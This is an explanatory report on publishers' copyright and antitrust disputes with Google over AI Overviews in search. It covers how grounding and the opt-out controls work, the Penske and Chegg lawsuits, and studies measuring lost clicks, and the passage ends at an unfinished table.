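# Publisher lawsuits over AI answers in search results, and how earlier answer-box disputes were resolved

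## How search engines came to answer questions on the results page

Search engines such as Google and Microsoft's Bing answer many questions on the results page itself, with text that an AI system writes from other people's web pages. Newspapers, magazines and reference sites supply much of the material. Many of these publishers say the answers take their work and keep readers from visiting their sites. Since 2023, some have gone to court or to regulators under copyright law, competition law or both. Google maintains, for instance in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that its AI features help people find websites. Before generative AI, publishers and search companies fought for more than a decade over shorter extracts and answers, and those disputes are the closest precedents for the current ones.

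### From links to answers

A search engine crawls, indexes and ranks web pages. A program called a crawler (Google's main one is Googlebot) follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. The search engine stores these copies in an index that it can search in a fraction of a second. When somebody types a query, it picks the matching pages from the index and orders them by relevance and quality. The ordinary list of results comes from these stored copies rather than from the live web.

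For years, search engines mainly returned a list of links, each with a title and a snippet, an extract of a line or two. A reader who wanted more had to click. Publishers let Google copy their pages in return for these visits, called referral traffic, rather than for money. In *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the claims of two local newspaper companies, which quoted a Google News manager describing "a balance" between what Google gains by indexing content and what publishers gain in traffic.

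Google then began to put answers on the page. In May 2012 it launched knowledge panels, boxes of facts about a person, place or thing, drawn from its own database, the Knowledge Graph. In January 2014 it added featured snippets, each a passage that Google copies from one web page and shows above the ordinary results, with a link to the source. It also added boxes for lyrics, weather and sports scores. All of these are answer boxes, meaning displays from before generative AI that answer the query themselves.

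Google then began using a language model to write the answers. It announced a test version, Search Generative Experience (SGE), in May 2023 and released it to US users in general as AI Overviews in May 2024. An AI Overview summarizes several web pages at the top of the results page and links to some of them. In March 2025, Google introduced AI Mode, which replaces the list of links with a conversation, as an experiment for paying subscribers. It opened AI Mode to all US users that May. By June 2026, Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews and over a billion of AI Mode.

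A featured snippet quotes one publisher and credits it, while an AI Overview usually combines material from several publishers into sentences that none of them wrote. This difference complicates nearly every legal claim that follows.

### One query, step by step

Google, in its current guide for website owners, uses the example of someone who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that one would add to the ordinary results, and often it shows none. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google said that overviews may not appear for breaking news, where minute-by-minute accuracy matters, and that it tries not to show them for highly sensitive topics or for searches with little reliable information on the web.

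If the lawn question passes, the model may write more queries and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's examples for the weedy lawn are searches for good weedkillers, chemical-free ways to remove weeds, and ways to prevent them. The user doesn't see these searches, but they widen the set of pages the answer can draw on.

Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve relevant pages from the index for each query. A page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and may show a snippet from it, so AI Overviews draw on roughly the same pages as normal search, except those from sites that have opted out.

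The system then gives the model the question and the text of those pages, and the model writes its answer from that text, a process called grounding. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, and when the retrieved pages are part of its input, the most likely continuation is one that agrees with them. AI Overviews uses a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models.

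Finally, Google places links within the text and around it. Google describes them as links to pages that support the information in the answer, and an earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, explained that its models identify more supporting pages while the response is being written. A linked page therefore backs up a statement but may not be the page the model took it from, which is awkward for a publisher trying to prove that an answer used a particular article.

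AI Mode works like AI Overviews but runs more searches. It answers a wider range of questions, keeps context from one question to the next, and often shows different links than an AI Overview does for the same query.

### Training and grounding

Publishers object to two uses of their pages. The first is training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers on a large body of text before anyone asks it a question. The second is grounding, which means fetching pages when someone asks a question.

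The fullest public account of both comes from the US government's monopoly case against Google, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google trains its Gemini models on a dataset called the Google Common Corpus. Its text comes from a store of web documents, and an internal description of the store's main collection refers to public pages that Googlebot has visited in recent months. The same crawler thus gathers material for both search and training. In the first round of training, a model learns to predict language from this text. A second round, on narrower data, teaches it particular skills such as answering questions.

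A trained model has no information from after its cutoff date. The court gave the example of a model trained on data up to October 2024, which could not answer a question about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Retraining takes weeks or months and is expensive. Models also handle little-known facts badly and sometimes invent plausible ones. Grounding addresses both weaknesses by letting the model work from web pages, including ones published that morning, so a search company still wants fresh journalism after it has finished training.

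The legal claims therefore differ. A complaint about training concerns bulk copying that happened out of sight, and the finished model may never print anything that a publisher would recognise. With grounding, a publisher can compare a particular answer with a particular article and argue that the answer replaces the article. Grounding is also much easier to remedy than training, because a site that withdraws from grounding disappears from new answers within days. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google told the UK's competition regulator it could not feasibly remove content already added to its search AI models.

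### What the opt-out controls did in May 2024

An opt-out control is a technical signal that tells a search engine not to crawl a site's pages, quote them or use them for AI. Publishers had several such controls when AI Overviews launched, but each had limitations.

The oldest control is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists which crawlers may fetch which of its pages. Google's main crawlers obey it. But AI Overviews had no separate crawler to block, because they drew on the index that Googlebot builds for search. A site could keep its text out of the overviews by blocking Googlebot, but that would also keep the text out of ordinary search. Google noted in its documentation that month that blocking Googlebot also blocks all its other crawlers. An ordinary robots.txt rule controls only whether a crawler may fetch a page, not how anyone uses the content afterwards. *Google's Illyes*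 (Southern, 2026) reports that Google still described the standard this way in a company video in October 2026. By 2023 Google had made one exception, a special entry called Google-Extended that does govern use, but it did not apply to AI Overviews.

Publishers can limit snippets through controls in a page's code. A page with the `nosnippet` tag gets no extract in search results; `max-snippet` caps the extract at a chosen number of characters; `data-nosnippet` keeps a marked part of the page out of the extract. According to the April 2024 version of Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, SGE overviews would not show text that a site had blocked with `nosnippet`, or text beyond the `max-snippet` limit. But the same tags governed the ordinary extract, so a publisher that used `nosnippet` to stay out of AI Overviews was left with only a title and link in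 the normal results, possibly with a small image.

That promise also covered only what the overviews would show and did not mention training. By March 2025, PPC Land (2025) reported, Google had added that `nosnippet` prevents the use of a page's content as "a direct input" to AI answers, a stronger commitment that still did not cover training. Google's current specification has two technical limitations. Googlebot has to fetch a page before it can read the tags, so it cannot see `nosnippet` on a site that blocks it in robots.txt. The snippet limits also do not cover most structured data, the labelled facts such as recipe details that many publishers add to their pages to improve their search listings.

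In July 2023 Danielle Romain, Google's vice-president for trust, acknowledged in *A principled approach to evolving choice and control for web content* (2023) that the existing controls dated from before the new AI uses. On September 28 she announced Google-Extended, a control for generative AI, in *An update on web publisher controls* (2023). A site can list the name Google-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler uses it. Googlebot fetches the page as before, and Google then checks the entry to decide what it may do with the copy.

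When AI Overviews launched, the Google-Extended entry applied to Google's chatbot, by then renamed from Bard to Gemini, and to Vertex AI, a service for software developers, but not to AI Overviews. In February 2024, Google had added a line to its documentation stating that Google-Extended does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024). A publisher could therefore block Google-Extended without harming its search ranking, but doing so did not keep its content out of AI Overviews.

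In October 2024 the *Financial Times* told a House of Lords committee that Google-Extended covered only training, and that a site could refuse grounding only by leaving Google Search. Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024) called this inaccurate, because Google-Extended did stop grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI. For AI Overviews, however, the letter cited the snippet controls. The newspaper was therefore wrong about those products but had a fair point about search. In May 2024 no setting let a publisher keep an ordinary link and extract in search results while staying out of AI Overviews.

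In June 2026, Google began testing a switch in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Search Engine Journal, the test started with some UK sites in the same week that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to give publishers more control. The worldwide rollout finished on August 31, according to the consultancy Something Inc. Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, states that the switch is not a factor in ranking elsewhere in Search. The switch also doesn't control whether Google uses a site's content to train AI models. For that, Google directs site owners to Google-Extended, which now also covers the models that write AI answers in Search.

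On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also said that they would honour a single robots.txt entry that lets sites opt out of AI training. An Anthropic engineer who wrote the specification said that his company had started building support for it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027 and Google in early 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet given dates. The two sides disagree about whether all these settings add up to a real choice.

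### The two bodies of law

Copyright protects the particular words, images or arrangement that an author produced, but not facts or ideas. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory, however much work had gone into collecting them. Anyone may therefore read an article on lawn care and report in their own words which weedkiller it recommends, but reprinting its paragraphs could infringe copyright. AI answers are harder to classify because the system may have to copy a whole article, including its wording, to extract the facts. US law excuses some copying as fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Unlike the US, the EU gives press publishers a separate right over the online reuse of their articles beyond very short extracts.

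Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, allows a company to be big, or even a monopoly, and to hurt other businesses through ordinary competition. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out instead of outdoing them, and Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids the abuse of a dominant position. A private plaintiff in the US must also show antitrust injury, which the court in *Helena World Chronicle*, quoting an older Supreme Court case, defined as "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent". A newspaper's loss of readers to a better product is real harm but does not meet this definition.

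On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act. The Justice Department and eleven states had brought the case in October 2020. Mehta found that Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers for more than a decade to make its search engine the default, and that these deals had denied rivals the users and data they needed to compete. Publishers have since cited his finding that Google has monopoly power in general search, though the ruling did not concern how Google treats publishers. The government later asked for an order letting websites opt out of AI uses, but Mehta refused in his September 2025 remedies opinion, saying such an order was unrelated to Google's unlawful acts.

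### The main disputes

The table shows the status of the disputes as of early December 2026. The older disputes concern snippets, news extracts and answer boxes. The government's monopoly case belongs to neither the older nor the newer group, but it comes up throughout the newer disputes.

| Dispute | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Copiepresse v. Google (Belgian newspapers, copyright) | 2006–2012 | The newspapers won in court, and the parties then settled |
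| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into Google Search | 2011–2013 | The agency closed it after Google made voluntary commitments |
| German press publishers' law and VG Media v. Google | 2013–2019 | The EU's Court of Justice held that the law could not apply |
| Spain's compulsory fee for news extracts | 2014–2022 | Google shut Google News in Spain, and reopened it after the law changed |
| Genius v. Google (song lyrics in an answer box) | 2019–2023 | Genius lost, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case |
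| French competition authority and Google (payment for news) | 2019–2024 | The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 and €250 million in 2024 |
| Payment laws in Australia and Canada | 2021 and 2023 | Google agreed to pay publishers in both countries |
| United States v. Google (search monopoly) | from 2020 | Google lost in 2024; the court set remedies in 2025 |
| Helena World Chronicle v. Google and two other US antitrust suits | from 2023 | Google won dismissal of all three in 2026 |
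| US copyright suits by publishers over AI answers | from 2023 | Continuing |
| European Commission investigation of Google's use of publishers' content for AI | from December 2025 | Continuing |
| UK CMA conduct requirement on Google's AI search features | from January 2026 | In force since June 2026 |

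## What publishers claim and what search companies answer

Publishers and Google broadly agree on how search works but disagree about the relationship it created. Publishers say they traded their pages for visits, and that Google changed the terms on its own because no publisher could realistically leave. Google says it provides a free service, which it may redesign whenever a change would serve users better. The fullest statements of both positions come from the three US antitrust suits brought by Helena World Chronicle, Chegg and Penske Media and dismissed in 2026.

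### Who sued, and over what losses

Helena World Chronicle, which publishes a local newspaper in Arkansas, sued Google in December 2023 on behalf of US news publishers, while Google was still testing SGE. Emmerich Newspapers, a Mississippi chain, joined in 2024. The two companies alleged that Google had been taking their readers and advertising revenue for years, first with news extracts and then with AI. They asked for damages and for an order that would let publishers opt out of SGE and still appear in search results.

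Most of the newspapers' suit had little to do with AI answers. Google's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) responded to five counts, which also covered Google's purchases of YouTube, Android and DeepMind, its agreement with Apple and an alleged monopoly of online news. One count accused Google of tying "the provision of search traffic" to the supply of news for republishing and AI training. Google replied that it was not selling the newspapers two products, so it could not have tied them. It added that people also get their news from television, podcasts and apps.

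Chegg, a subscription homework-help service rather than a news publisher, relied on search to reach students who had not yet signed up. It sued Google on February 24, 2025, the day it reported that quarterly revenue had fallen 24% from a year earlier, to $143.5 million. Its chief executive, Nathan Schultz, said that visits from non-subscribers were down 49% in January 2025, compared with a fall of 8% in the second quarter of 2024, and blamed AI Overviews. Chegg sought damages and an order to stop the conduct. The timing of the decline is consistent with that explanation, but Chegg had already told investors in May 2023, a year before AI Overviews launched, that ChatGPT was slowing its growth. Its shares then lost almost half their value in a day.

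Penske Media sued Google on September 12, 2025, in what Search Engine Land's *Penske Media sues Google, says AI Overviews hurt revenue, traffic* called the first suit by a major US publisher over AI Overviews. Penske owns more than 25 titles, including Rolling Stone, Variety, Billboard and The Hollywood Reporter. It employs nearly 800 people in publishing and counts over 120 million US visitors a month.

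In Penske Media Corporation's *Complaint* (2025), the company gave two main figures for its own sites. By early 2025, about a fifth of the searches that returned a link to one of them also produced an AI Overview. And by the end of 2024, its affiliate revenue from search had fallen by more than a third from its peak. (Affiliate revenue is the commission a site earns when a reader follows a link in, say, a product review and buys something.)

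Penske attributes its affiliate loss to fewer referrals from Google Search, but AI Overviews may explain only part of that drop. Penske gives no date for the peak, and it says the share of searches with an AI Overview rose to a fifth between late 2024 and early 2025, so at least part of the loss came before the overviews were that common.

Penske asked for damages, which US antitrust law triples for a plaintiff that wins. It also asked for either a fair price for the use of its articles or the profits Google had made from them. It requested a permanent injunction but did not specify what Google would have to change.

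### The trade as publishers describe it

Penske Media Corporation describes search as a market in which publishers supply content to the search engine in exchange for referral traffic rather than money.

One of Penske's examples is an article that Rolling Stone ran the day after Ozzy Osbourne's death in July 2025, by a journalist who had interviewed him more than 20 times. The article is free to read, and Rolling Stone earns money by showing advertisements to visitors. Penske's sites earn more if visitors buy something through a review or eventually subscribe. If someone reads the best of the article on Google's page and doesn't visit the site, Rolling Stone earns nothing from that reader, even if the answer credits it.

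Penske quotes Google as evidence that the trade was real. In 2020 Google wrote of a "fundamental fair exchange" with the web, in which sites get free traffic that they can make money from. In an early statement of its philosophy, Google said its goal was "to have people leave our website as quickly as possible". Publishers say they never charged Google for crawling because of this exchange.

In Penske's account, Google broke the arrangement in two stages. From the early 2010s it put more and more of other people's text into answer boxes, including People Also Ask, a list of related questions that open to show extracts. Then it introduced language models. Penske accepts that Google may use its pages to produce search results, but says Google now also uses them to republish extracts, train models and ground answers.

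Penske argues that each of these extra uses has its own value, and it points to companies that pay. The Association of American Publishers had counted more than 50 AI licensing deals for text by April 2025. The New York Times had licensed its articles to Amazon. Some deals involve a flat fee for training, while Perplexity, an AI search company, has offered publishers a share of revenue when its answers cite them. A court could therefore estimate the price of a grounding licence, at least roughly. Penske alleges that Google takes the same content for its search products without paying.

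Penske also objects that the AI answer competes with the article behind it. It quotes a senior Google engineer acknowledging that direct answers reduce search referral traffic and make it harder for publishers to earn money. Penske Media Corporation's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on February 12, opens with the charge that "Google has shattered the longstanding bargain that allows the open internet to exist." Penske claims two injuries: Google pays nothing for the new uses, and it sends fewer visitors in return for the old one.

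### Why publishers say they cannot leave

Publishers say they can't replace Google with another trading partner if they dislike its new terms. They cite Judge Mehta's 2024 finding that Google handled 89.2% of US general searches, compared with Bing's 5.5%, and 94.9% of general searches on mobile devices. Penske Media Corporation says Google provides "almost all" of its search traffic and denies that social media could fill the gap. People who type a question into a search engine want that information now, whereas they may come across a link in a social media feed by chance.

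The argument depends on comparing today's search market with a hypothetical competitive one. If there were five search engines of equal size and one required publishers to grant AI rights in order to be listed, a publisher could refuse and lose perhaps a fifth of its search visits. If enough publishers refused, that engine's index would be worse than the other four, so it would have to drop the requirement or pay. Because Google dominates search, a publisher that refuses its terms loses nearly all its search traffic, while Google loses one site among millions.

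Penske has some evidence that people in the industry see it this way. An internal Google document, made public in the government's monopoly case, said the arrangement "is considered a forced choice" for publishers. An OpenAI executive testified in the same case that his company lacks Google's leverage over publishers because it sends them less traffic. The chief executive of People Inc., a large magazine publisher, complained that Google's AI was impossible to block because Google used a single crawler.

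Penske says the opt-out controls did not solve this, because publishers that used the `nosnippet` tag lost more visits than they had lost to the extracts. *Penske Media files major antitrust lawsuit targeting Google AI content use*, an article by PPC Land, quotes a further allegation that Google still trained its search AI on a site's pages when the site had opted out through Google-Extended.

Both of Penske's filings predate the Search Console switch, but Penske anticipated such a control in its original complaint. It argued that publishers would hesitate to use one because Google places the AI answer above the links. A magazine that opts out would still appear below an AI answer, but that answer would be written from its competitors' articles. The switch weakens the claim that publishers have no choice, but it does not resolve this objection.

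Lawyers call the alleged conduct reciprocal dealing, in which a firm supplies one thing only to those who supply something in return. John Mark Newman, an antitrust professor at the University of Memphis, told Columbia Journalism Review that Penske's argument drew partly on history. Penske cites a 1965 Supreme Court decision that counted reciprocity among the practices antitrust law forbids. Its amended complaint also alleged tying on the users' side of the market, because people who want Google's search results must take AI Overviews with them.

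Since lost readers alone are not antitrust injury, Penske Media Corporation also describes two kinds of harm to competition. The first is harm to Google's potential competitors. OpenAI and others have paid publishers sums reported in the tens of millions of dollars for content that Google gets for free, which gives Google a cost advantage it did not earn by building a better product. The second is harm to readers. Fewer visits mean less revenue for publishers and fewer reporters, and eventually less worthwhile content to find. The cost advantage is easier to test because licence fees appear in contracts, while the decline in journalism may take years to show up and has many other causes.

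### Google's answer

In public, Google mostly talks about what users want. Shortly after Penske sued, Markham Erickson, Google's vice-president for government affairs, said in remarks reprinted by Search Engine Land that people increasingly want "contextual answers and summaries" rather than facts and ten blue links. He also promised that Google would not abandon the old model. A company spokesperson, José Castañeda, told Columbia Journalism Review that Google sends "billions of clicks to sites across the web" every day. He added that AI Overviews lead people to search more, giving them new chances to find a site.

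Penske objects that Google has published no data to back this up. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks were "relatively stable", but gave no figures. Even if she was right, newspapers and magazines could have lost clicks to other kinds of site. Erickson more or less conceded this when he said that the location of valuable content "is shifting". Google can therefore cite "billions of clicks" to rebut the charge that it has stopped sending people to the web, but not to rebut Penske's complaint about its own traffic.

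In court, Google has argued more about what it owes publishers than about click numbers. The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) describes the motion that Google filed on January 12, 2026. Google's main argument is that it never had a deal with publishers to break. It says that it neither sells nor guarantees search traffic, and that users decide whether to click. On this argument, Google could not have attached conditions to a sale because it sold nothing.

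Publishers never signed a contract promising them a number of visitors, and Google has always changed its rankings without asking them. A site that fell from first place to fifteenth in an ordinary update had no claim against Google. Penske's lawyers respond that years of mutual benefit amount to an agreement even without a contract. They say Google's part of that agreement was to provide listings that actually bring in readers, which is different from forcing anyone to click.

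Google also argues that it has no duty to deal with publishers on the terms they prefer. Businesses in the US, including monopolists, can generally choose whom they deal with. Google reasons that if it may leave a site out of its index altogether, it may also list the site in a way that brings fewer visits. Penske Media Corporation replies that it is challenging Google's requirement that publishers hand over content for AI in order to be listed, and is not asking for access to anything Google built. Penske also says it objects only to how Google gets the material for AI Overviews, not to the feature's existence.

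The argument Google makes both in public and in court is that AI Overviews improve its search product. It regards them as another way to present search results, like featured snippets or knowledge panels, and says that nobody has to read them and the links are still there. Google also points out that Bing and DuckDuckGo combine AI answers with search. It argues that neither has the market power to force an unwanted feature on users, so their choice suggests that searchers like it. Penske replies that DuckDuckGo lets users turn its AI features off, while Google does not offer its search engine without AI Overviews.

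Microsoft, which owns Bing, has been more willing than Google to say that the old exchange of content for distribution needs replacing. In a February 2026 post that Penske quotes in its brief, a Microsoft executive wrote that this exchange "does not translate cleanly to an AI-first world".

Google responds to the charge of coercion by saying that any publisher may withdraw from its index. If a publisher feels unable to, Google says, the pressure comes from other publishers competing for the same readers. For example, two entertainment magazines that cover the same film might both prefer that neither supplied content to Google's AI, but if one withdraws alone, the other gets its readers. Google didn't create that rivalry, and a publisher would face some of it under any search engine. Penske Media Corporation argues that publishers give in because of Google's unlawful power, not fair competition.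 Both forces are probably at work, and the magazines would be under much less pressure if their readers were spread across several search engines.

Google also denies that competition has suffered. It argues that Penske can license the same articles to OpenAI, Amazon and anyone else while Google uses them, and that Penske's own list of licensing deals shows a healthy market. Google adds that antitrust law encourages companies to obtain materials cheaply, and that it has not stopped rival search engines from getting the same pages for free. Penske says the deals show that other companies pay because they have to, and that Google would too if it lacked a monopoly.

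Google asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit without another chance to amend it. It said that Chegg and Penske, which share a law firm, and their lawyers were "now on their fourth complaint" over the same conduct, according to MLex's *Google seeks dismissal with prejudice of amended publisher antitrust claims* (2026). In an earlier motion, Google had called one of Penske's proposed markets "massively overbroad and implausible", as The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* reports. Penske had defined online publishing to include news, periodicals, reports and other information on the web, and Google said that no company could monopolise a market that large.

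Search companies can also rely on the rule that nobody owns facts. If an AI Overview names the best-reviewed earbuds in its own words, Rolling Stone may lose a visit and a commission without the overview taking anything the magazine owns.

### The case for new legislation

Some scholars and legislators think existing law is a poor fit for the dispute. If an AI answer copies none of an article's wording and the search engine has simply become more convenient, the publisher may have no copyright or antitrust claim, even if the answer takes most of the article's commercial value. Judge Mehta wrote in his September 2025 opinion that he did not doubt publishers "face new challenges" from generative AI, but that he had no evidence on which to base a remedy. A legislature could decide whether publishers should have a right to payment or a right to refuse, without first having to find a violation.

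The proposals differ in what they would give publishers:

- **Payment.** Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposed in 2023 that providers of generative AI pay a levy for the benefit of human authors. In 2024, Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia argued for a legal right to remuneration when companies train models on protected works. A right limited to training would leave out grounding, which is what publishers fear most in search.
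- **Refusal.** In July 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that use their copyrighted works for AI without consent.
- **Bargaining.** Senator Amy Klobuchar's Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which the News/Media Alliance, a US publishers' group, supported, would let publishers negotiate jointly with large platforms. It cleared a Senate committee in 2022 but did not become law. Of the three approaches, this one deals most directly with the magazines that cannot afford to withdraw alone.

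Under a statute, someone would have to set the price and decide who counts as a publisher, and large companies are better placed to influence both decisions. A right broad enough to cover summaries of facts could also restrict journalists, librarians and anyone else who reports what they have read. The German and Spanish laws on news extracts did not work as their supporters had hoped.

### What evidence or a ruling could settle

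Much of the argument is about fairness, which no court can measure. But the two sides also disagree on several points that have answers.

1. **How many visits would publishers receive if AI answers did not appear?** A comparison of the same queries with and without an AI Overview would show this, provided that it separated publishers from other sites. Google has the data to do it.
2. **Does an unwritten exchange of pages for visits count as a transaction?** If it does, a court can ask whether Google attached an unlawful condition. If visits are only a by-product of a free service, the reciprocal dealing claim has nothing to stand on.
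3. **Are AI Overviews a separate product?** Evidence that many people want search without them, and would switch them off if they could, would help Penske. Evidence that people treat them as ordinary results would help Google.
4. **Would Google pay for content if it had competition?** Bing is a useful test. If Microsoft can also ground its answers in publishers' pages without paying, despite its small share of searches, then Google's monopoly probably isn't what keeps the price at zero. If Microsoft has to pay, Penske's theory looks much better.
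5. **Will publishers leave AI Overviews now that they can do so and stay in search?** Large numbers of departures would suggest that they had never consented. A low number would be harder to interpret, since publishers might stay because they value the links or because they fear that a competitor will take their place.
6. **Does an AI answer take a publisher's expression, or only its facts?** This depends on the wording of particular answers and on how judges treat the copies that a search company makes along the way.

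## Whether AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites

AI Overviews reduce clicks on the searches where they appear. The best experiment so far found a reduction of about 40%, and most of the weaker studies also found a reduction. The number of visits a particular publisher has lost to them is much harder to estimate, because Overviews appear on only some searches and publishers have also lost search visitors for unrelated reasons.

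### A randomised experiment

In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen paid 1,065 US adults to install a desktop Chrome extension that could alter Google's results page (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It deleted AI Overviews for 374 people as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It changed nothing for 396 people and sent the other 295 to AI Mode for every search. Each person took part for two weeks, and data collection ended on February 10.

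The researchers randomly assigned who saw the overviews, so a ranking update or a new chatbot would have affected both main groups equally. For the group that never saw overviews, the extension also recorded when Google would have shown one, which let the researchers compare the same kind of search with and without an overview.

Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search, 39.8% fewer than the 0.62 made by people whose extension hid it, according to PPC Land, which covered the June revision of the paper. The share of zero-click searches, in which the user clicks no result, rose from 54% to 73%. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension only hid overviews. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the researchers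 later swapped the groups and saw the effect reverse.

Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference, although Google chooses the position and its choice may depend on the kind of query. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. The effect was clear for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total, but not for searches for a particular site or for something to buy. Those groups were smaller, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in them.

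The links inside the overviews did little to make up for this. Agarwal and Sen wrote in an article on the policy implications that they accounted for about 8% of clicks.

AI Mode seems to reduce clicks further. The AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. But many in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed other extensions to get the normal results back, and those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least. The researchers therefore treat this result as exploratory.

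The experiment's main limitation for the publishers' lawsuits is that it counted clicks to outside websites of every kind, from newspapers to shops. It also left out phones, measured visits rather than revenue, and lasted only two weeks per person, which is too short to see how people's habits change or how publishers respond.

### Wikipedia and Reddit

Google introduced AI Overviews in some countries before others and withheld them from some kinds of content. Researchers have used these differences to look for effects on whole websites over longer periods.

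Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied search visits to English Wikipedia articles and their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024. Americans, who got AI Overviews in May 2024, account for about 40% of the English edition's traffic. Most readers of the other two editions live in European countries that did not yet have the feature. The researchers compared the change in search visits to each English article after May with the change for its German or French version. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both versions equally, such as a news event that made people look up the same subject in every language.

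English search visits fell by 5.45% relative to German, across 499,927 pairs of articles, and by 4.82% relative to French, across 530,873 pairs. The researchers put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month. (Other papers still cite the figure of about 15% from an earlier draft.)

These percentages are much smaller than the 40% in the experiment, but they include many visits that AI Overviews could not have affected. Most readers of English Wikipedia were outside the US, and Google showed overviews on only some searches. If American readers accounted for the entire drop, their visits from search fell by about 13%. The true figure for American readers is probably somewhat lower, because AI Overviews reached Britain and India in August 2024.

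The result assumes that the different language editions would have kept moving together without AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the effect remained statistically clear as long as any divergence after the launch was no more than 40% of the largest one before it for German, and 35% for French, which is a fairly narrow margin. A comparison with Japanese gave a much larger fall, 16.53%, over a shorter period. The direction of the effect therefore looks more reliable than its exact size. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the measure of referrals.

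*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that activity on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, increased after Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. The study followed 105,012 forums from January 2024 to July 2025. It used sexually explicit forums as the comparison group because Google's policy keeps them out of AI Overviews but not out of ordinary search results. Daily comments in the other forums rose by 12% relative to the explicit ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

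Their explanation is that a summary can replace a fact but not a discussion. Someone looking up the capital of France needs only the overview, while someone curious about living in Paris may follow the link and join in. Comments increased 2.3 times as much in forums about opinions and experiences as in factual ones. After Google launched the more conversational AI Mode, that difference disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of commenters.

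This is good evidence against the idea that AI answers harm every site, but it is less informative about newspapers. Zhang and colleagues counted comments, not visits, and a forum can gain commenters while losing readers who don't comment. Unlike most publishers, Reddit also has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the sites that AI Overviews cite most often.

### What Pew's panel did

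The most widely quoted figures come from *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025 by Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. Pew used software to record the browsing of 900 adults, with their consent, in March 2025. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI Overview.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined what people did immediately after each visit to a results page. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when the page had an AI overview, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without.

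These click rates are lower than those in the experiment partly because Pew counted only the next action after each page view, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click that followed a search. The relative gap is similar, at 47% in Pew's data and 40% in the experiment.

Pew did not control who saw an overview, so it could not establish that overviews caused the gap. Longer queries and questions were more likely to produce an overview, and people asking a question may be content with a short answer however Google presents it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but those factors don't fully capture what a person wants from a search. Pew also collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, after the searches had taken place, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview in between.

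Google told reporters that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. The objection to the queries was reasonable in principle, but the later experiment suggests that it matters less than one might expect. In the April draft, people whose overviews were hidden made 0.61 outside clicks on searches that would have shown one and 0.66 on all other searches. Without overviews, the two kinds of search led to nearly as many clicks, so most of the gap in clicks in that sample came from the overview itself.

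### From one search to total traffic

Sites' total loss of visitors depends partly on how often Google shows an overview, so a fall of nearly half in clicks on some searches can mean a smaller loss overall.

Suppose that overviews cause the whole gap in Pew's figures and don't change how often people search. At a click rate of 15%, 1,000 visits to results pages without overviews would produce 150 clicks. If a share *s* of those pages carried an overview, the click rate on them would be seven percentage points lower, and total clicks would fall to 1,000 × (0.15 − 0.07*s*). As a proportion of the original 150 clicks, the loss would be 0.07*s* ÷ 0.15, or about 47% of *s*.

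| Share of results pages with an overview | Clicks from pages with an overview | Clicks from the other pages | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
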